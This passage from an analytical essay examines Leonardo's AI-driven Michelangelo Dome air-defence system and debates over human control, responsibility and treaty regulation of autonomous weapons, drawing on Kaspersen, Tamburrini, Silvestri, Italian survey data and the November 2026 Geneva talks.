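On 3 December 2025, six days after the Dome's launch, the new Italian version of the SAMP/T air-defence missile system had its first qualification firing. A Leonardo radar guided the missile to its interception, at a longer range than the system had reached in any previous land trial. Leonardo's *Michelangelo Security Dome development marks first achievement with successful air defence test* (2025) presented this as progress on the Dome. The test was good evidence for the radar, but it covered only a kill chain of one radar guiding one missile, and revealed little about how a kill web would handle twenty targets.

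The Dome was also the centrepiece of the industrial plan that Cingolani presented on 12 March 2026. He forecast €21 billion in business opportunities by 2035. Decode39's *Leonardo bets on AI-powered “Michelangelo Dome” for next-gen defense* divides this into €6 billion by 2030 and €15 billion over the following five years, and quotes him calling the estimates "fairly conservative and reasonable". These figures are for potential business, not confirmed orders. He said that 20 countries had expressed interest but did not name them, according to Breaking Defense's *Leonardo to launch Michelangelo air defense dome test in Ukraine* (2026). Customers could buy just the software with a plug-in module called MC5, which connects existing equipment, or a whole package including missiles from MBDA, a European manufacturer 25% owned by Leonardo.

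Cingolani was selling a service as well as a product. FlightGlobal reported him as saying that the threats were changing every month and that Leonardo would change just as often. Frequent updates make sense against drones that keep changing, but they complicate human control. An officer learns from experience when to distrust the computer, and a new version may make different mistakes. Commanders would also need to check after each update that the software still applied their firing rules in the same way.

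Late on 9 April the Italian government decided not to give Cingolani a second term. Wall joked in *Aviation Week*'s *Debrief* column that the Dome had "claimed its first target". Some commentators believed that the United States had pushed for his removal because it disliked the Dome and saw the GCAP fighter as a competitor to its F-35. Gilli thought this absurd. He argued that if the United States had wanted to block a European air-defence project, it would have picked the European Sky Shield Initiative, which had two dozen members, while the Dome was still struggling for support.

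Another explanation is that the government wanted more ammunition and had come to think Cingolani was too focused on digital technology. UNDEF reports that some experts thought he had lost favour by neglecting the mass production of munitions and hardware. Gilli also said that Leonardo's excellent financial results had not yet led to a proportionate increase in output. This explanation seems more plausible than American pressure, though the government never explained itself properly.

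At his farewell briefing in May, Cingolani said, "It is not necessary that I understand." He still defended the state's stake in the company. He said a defence firm that pursued only profit might decide to sell to an enemy country, and government ownership helped prevent that. This was a more useful answer to the problem of bad users than the education he had recommended earlier, but it does not address what a weapon does by itself once an ally has switched it on.

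In an interview with HuffPost Italia in September 2026, four months after leaving Leonardo, Cingolani repeated his argument that AI is a neutral tool, saying that it has no ambition to dominate and that the problem is the people who use it. The Dome makes it harder to say who the user is. If it shot down a light aircraft, the users could include the officer who approved the batch, the commander who wrote the rule and the government that bought the system. Leonardo's engineers would not count as users, even if they had updated the software the week before.

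### The test in Ukraine

Cingolani had announced in March that Leonardo was building the first component of the Dome "for our friends in Ukraine", with delivery due by the end of 2026. He called this "kind of proof that it's a very effective approach". Ukraine's interest carried some weight, since few countries know more about air defence, but the approach still had to be tested. In May he said that the test would take place in November and that the system would face drone attacks.

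His successor, Lorenzo Mariani, kept the project and told investors on 31 July that the test would take place by the end of the year (Fiorenza, 2026, *Leonardo plans to test Michelangelo Dome in Ukraine and expects AFV contracts*). In early September he confirmed the schedule but spoke only of "the final part of the year". LB.ua's *Italy’s Leonardo to Test New Michelangelo Dome Air-Defence Shield in Ukraine* (2026) specifies that the first phase would test the counter-drone component in combat, before larger NATO exercises in 2027. Those exercises should include trials against ballistic missiles, the threat that Cingolani's 180-second argument was about.

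The order makes practical sense because Russia sends drones over Ukraine almost every night. It also means the Dome will begin with the targets that are hardest to tell from civilian aircraft. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since 2022, which removes most of the risk. Good performance there will therefore not show that the system can be trusted near a working airport in Italy.

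Euronews' *Leonardo opens Ukraine branch* (2026) lists battlefield data for AI among the purposes of Leonardo's new Ukrainian subsidiary, alongside drones and tests of the Dome. Such data could make the software better at recognising drones. If Leonardo also recorded how long officers took to approve each shot and how often they overrode the computer, the data could help answer the question that Cingolani left open.

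By early December 2026, Leonardo did not appear to have announced that the test had taken place. Cingolani's November date had passed, and Mariani's deadline was less than four weeks away.

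## How arms-control and AI-ethics writers answer him

In *Leonardo e Michelangelo guerrafondai*, the Italian journalist Ciarrocca objected to the name of the Michelangelo Dome. He already disliked that the company Cingolani ran had made Leonardo da Vinci, who bought caged birds to set them free, a byword for attack helicopters and targeting systems. He saw some logic in calling the radar Kronos, since Cronus ate his children, but thought the name Michelangelo made matters worse by borrowing the dome of St Peter's to ease the buyer's conscience. He compared the name with calling bombs "intelligent" and wars "peace operations", and argued that such names gradually change how people think.

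Ciarrocca was a little hard on the choice of artist. Michelangelo took charge of Florence's fortifications in 1529, shortly before an imperial army besieged the city, so his is a reasonable name for a defensive system. "Dome" is more misleading, because a dome only shelters the people under it, and Cingolani also wanted the system to deal with ships and ground troops. Ciarrocca did not discuss AI or the order to fire, but whether a weapon is purely defensive matters a great deal to people who do.

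### Who answers for a tool

In May 2025, Anja Kaspersen rejected the idea behind Cingolani's neutral-tool argument during a panel on autonomous weapons at EuroDIG, a European internet governance conference, in Strasbourg. Nobody on the panel mentioned him. Kaspersen represented the IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, and had once directed disarmament affairs in Geneva. "We must stop treating AI as a bounded technological tool," she said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Pre 10* (2025).

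Kaspersen's main reason was that AI changes how people decide. Commanders who rely on it give more weight to statistical inference and less to experience. Armed forces also increasingly buy systems that a supplier has already trained, so users may have little say in the specifications. "Design decisions are never neutral," she said, because they determine what a system measures and which risks its users can see. Cingolani had said in 2024 that people must always work to make technology neutral, which is impossible if Kaspersen is right.

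Suppose Leonardo trained the Dome's software mainly on radar tracks from Ukraine's closed airspace. The software might then recognise drones very well but light aircraft poorly. An officer near an Italian airport who trusted it could misidentify a light aircraft without misusing the software.

Kaspersen did agree with Cingolani that responsibility lies with people, not with the tool. This is the best part of his argument, because it stops a general or a company from blaming the computer. But he mostly had bad users in mind, while she included everyone who designs, buys and oversees the system. Battistelli, Simoncelli and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligenza Artificiale*, list people whose responsibility a court might have to sort out after a fatal error. The list includes the designer, the head of the manufacturer (who was Cingolani in the Dome's case), the politician who adopted the system,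 the official who ordered it, the commanders and whoever switched it on.

In their 2019 paper *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. Each of the many people involved can say that their own part was small and that nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do. So even if Cingolani is right that people cause all the harm, a court may find none of them guilty.

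### The officer who may refuse

There is a good case for the final human order that Cingolani reportedly promised. The rule is simple, it has little downside when there is time to follow it, and the officer may notice something the software missed. But this case depends on the officer being able to refuse.

In *Intelligenza Artificiale e guerra*, the Italian defence analyst Silvestri (2026) agreed that one can always put a person into the process, but doubted that an officer could decide independently in a complex situation with very little time. He wrote the paper for a discussion in March 2026 and did not mention Cingolani. He also noted that an officer who wrongly refuses to fire takes all the blame, while one who wrongly approves shares it with the machine.

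To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a wrong refusal brings the officer ten units of blame, while a wrong approval brings her five because the other five fall on the machine. If she only wanted to minimise her expected blame, she would approve the shot unless she was more than two-thirds sure that the target was harmless. If both mistakes brought equal blame, she would refuse once she was more than half sure. Between those two thresholds, the shift in blame would lead her to approve firing at a target she believed was probably harmless. Real officers also care about who is in the aircraft, but their commanders could help by promising not to punish reasonable refusals.

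Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science in Naples, examined a real case of such pressure in his chapter of *Lo stato dell’Intelligenza Artificiale in ambito militare e le prospettive di regolazione* (2025), a report on military AI by Battistelli, Tamburrini and colleagues for Archivio Disarmo. Italy's foreign ministry helped fund the report and put it on its website, but the views are the researchers' own.

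The case comes from an investigation by +972 and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, into how the Israeli army chose targets to bomb in Gaza after October 2023. Anonymous members of the targeting division said that software had raised their output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, though people still had to approve each one. One member compared the work to a factory, said there was no time to look into a target properly, and felt that superiors judged the team by the number of targets it produced. Tests had reportedly found that the software misidentified up to 10% of targets, so at 100 targets a day, reviewers might have had ten mistakes to catch.

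Tamburrini concluded that a human in the loop is not enough, because reviewers also need time and superiors who do not push them to keep up with the machine. He drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people in a hurry tend to build a story from the information in front of them and forget what might be missing. Accepting a target on a screen is easy, but rejecting it means looking for something the screen does not show.

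The comparison with missile defence is imperfect, because the attacker decides how many missiles arrive, so a crew has no quota to meet, and shooting down a missile is very different from bombing a house. But the case weakens the argument that fast software gives people more time to decide, since according to these accounts the Israeli army used the time it saved to approve more targets.

Silvestri preferred that people exercise control before the battle. He expected jamming and cyber attacks to cut machines off from their controllers, and thought that the first army to exploit the speed of AI would force the others to follow. He wrote that controlling a machine while it acts might be an illusion, but that commanders can give it instructions beforehand and engineers can build in limits that it may never ignore. To instruct it well, commanders would have to understand its language and "personality".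 On this view, the rules written for the Dome in advance matter more than the orders officers give during an attack.

### When a veto may be enough

Amoroso and Tamburrini are less willing to rely on instructions given beforehand. They discuss a Dutch proposal to count planning as the moment of human control, and accept that it can work for a fixed target at a known position. It works badly for a weapon that looks for targets after launch, because civilians may arrive after the planning is done.

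They want human control to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, ensure that somebody answers for a crime, and leave decisions about people's lives to a being capable of moral judgement. Because the amount of control needed depends on the weapon and where it is used, they divide control into five levels, adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, and make the two strictest the default.

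| Level | Who does what | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Everywhere |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve | Targets that people chose during planning; people or crewed targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
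| 4 | Software selects and attacks while a person can stop it | Purely defensive systems that protect people from shells and rockets |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Almost nowhere |

Level 3 keeps a human in the loop, and level 4 keeps a human on the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini would permit level 4 for systems such as Iron Dome and Phalanx because requiring strict approval of every shot could make them useless and their targets are uncrewed. Six years later, Tamburrini still thought Iron Dome seemed to meet the conditions that the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed for lawful autonomous weapons. Its operators choose the site, mark out the area it will protect, and can switch it off.

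This supports Cingolani's position. If a ballistic missile were heading for Rome, two prominent supporters of human control might accept a supervisor with a working veto rather than require a human order for every shot.

His rule may be too weak for targets with people in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require an officer to approve an attack on a warship on the high seas, even with no civilians nearby, so that somebody could check whether the crew had surrendered. Cingolani's final order would satisfy that requirement, which is level 3. But over a populated part of Europe, they would want the officer to choose the target herself, with software at most suggesting alternatives. The difference hardly matters with one aircraft on the screen, since choosing it and approving it are nearly the same act. With thirty tracks, an officer who only has to approve can accept the software's choice without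 comparing them.

The Dome as a whole would therefore not qualify for the looser rule. Its missile-defence part might if Leonardo kept it separate, but a kill web is meant to join the parts together. The Red Cross also wants to limit the area in which an autonomous weapon operates, whereas Cingolani hoped national domes would merge into a continental one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat machine learning as a strong reason for stricter control, because a system that has learned its behaviour from data is harder to predict. They also want weapons to explain their recommendations in terms the operator can follow. They admit this may be impossible in a split-second defence, and suggest a display that colours each incoming object by how closely it resembles a known projectile. A similar display would suit the Dome.

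Even to veto an AI's actions, a remote controller needs a working connection. In 2023 the US Air Force let AI fly a fighter in a mock dogfight, with pilots aboard who could take over but never had to. Tamburrini noted that if nobody were on board, a distant controller's signal might arrive too late to correct the aircraft, and an enemy could jam the signal from a closer controller. The same problem would affect the 40 drones that Cingolani wanted the GCAP fighter to control.

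### Adversaries without scruples

Cingolani said at the Dome's launch that the West's adversaries do not care about ethical AI. Benjamin Tallis had made a fuller version of this argument six months earlier, on the panel with Kaspersen. Tallis works for Helsing, a German defence company that builds AI for military networks, but he was speaking for himself. He said arms races are bad but "it would be worse should we lose that arms race to authoritarian regimes".

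Tallis did not think that autonomous weapons raised an entirely new moral problem. Officers have always delegated limited tasks to trained and tested subordinates, and he saw no significant difference in delegating many of those tasks to a machine. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range already does this. He added that precise weapons kill fewer bystanders than the bombing raids of the past, and that democracies, which value their people, cannot accept the losses of a war of attrition. When a member of the audience brought up American drone strikes, he blamed the intent and analysis behind them rather than the technology, much as Cingolani would have.

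The comparison with subordinates works for reliability but less well for responsibility, because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order and a court can punish one who obeys it. Kaspersen added that a good subordinate understands what the commander wants and adapts when conditions change, which she thought no current system could do.

Austria's ambassador to the Council of Europe, Aloisia Wörgetter, told the same meeting that this was an "Oppenheimer moment" and called for a binding treaty by 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wanted the treaty to ban weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate others. Supporters of a treaty have a strong answer to Tallis. His argument works best against a country that gives up a weapon alone, whereas a treaty is supposed to restrain the adversary too. A treaty along the lines of the Red Cross proposal would also allow missile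 defence, so Europe would not have to choose between signing it and protecting Rome.

Armed forces sometimes restrain themselves without a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite Brimstone, a British missile that could search for its own targets inside a box the operator drew. That mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser. MBDA, which Leonardo partly owns, made the missile. Tallis could fairly reply that the Taliban had nothing comparable and that a war with Russia would be different.

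Kaspersen recalled that the talks on banning chemical weapons changed when the chemical industry joined, because companies saw an advantage in clear rules. Cingolani, who had endorsed a call for a treaty in 2017 and later ran an arms company, was unusually well placed to play a similar role.

### What Italians think

Most Italians seem to oppose autonomous weapons. In *Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare*, Battistelli and Farruggia (2025) report an online survey of a representative sample of 802 people, dated 3 February 2025, in which 74% were against the possible military use of such weapons and 15% were in favour. In 2019, 69% were against. With a sample of this size, chance can move a figure by about three points either way, so opposition has probably grown a little at most.

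In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that no circumstances justified using autonomous weapons. Only 18% would accept them against exclusively military targets, 12% as a last resort and 9% to reduce losses among their own soldiers. Sixty-five percent said humans should always keep control over decisions to attack, 8% would let the weapons react completely independently, and 21% thought the weapons should not exist.

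These answers support Cingolani's promise of a human order more than his Dome. The questions were also general, and someone who opposes "autonomous weapons" may still want a computer to stop a missile. About 85% of respondents said they knew little or nothing about the subject.

Battistelli and colleagues report that 61% of survey respondents said the state's government should answer for unjustified killings by military AI, more than named the armed forces or the manufacturers. This conflicts with the view that only the person using the weapon is responsible. Respondents were less worried than Cingolani about adversaries. Use by authoritarian governments was the only listed risk that more of them thought unlikely than likely.

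### Geneva, November 2026

Nearly two-thirds of those surveyed wanted the European Union, the United Nations or international treaties to regulate autonomous weapons. Battistelli and colleagues count Italy, with France, Germany and the Netherlands, among the states that would ban the most dangerous systems and regulate the rest. Russia, Israel and the United States oppose binding rules, so the dispute also divides Western states.

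The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Chris Painter, a former American cyber ambassador, warned at the Strasbourg meeting that a binding agreement would be very difficult in the short term. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

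More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final document. Løvold writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that the states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

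Russia's veto supports Cingolani's low opinion of at least one adversary. It also gives the other states a reason to negotiate elsewhere. Amoroso and Tamburrini foresaw this possibility in 2019 and pointed to the treaty against anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the convention. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons may have enough support, since 166 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024. If Italy joined such a treaty, the rules would bind the Italian state, which is Leonardo's largest shareholder, but not Russia.
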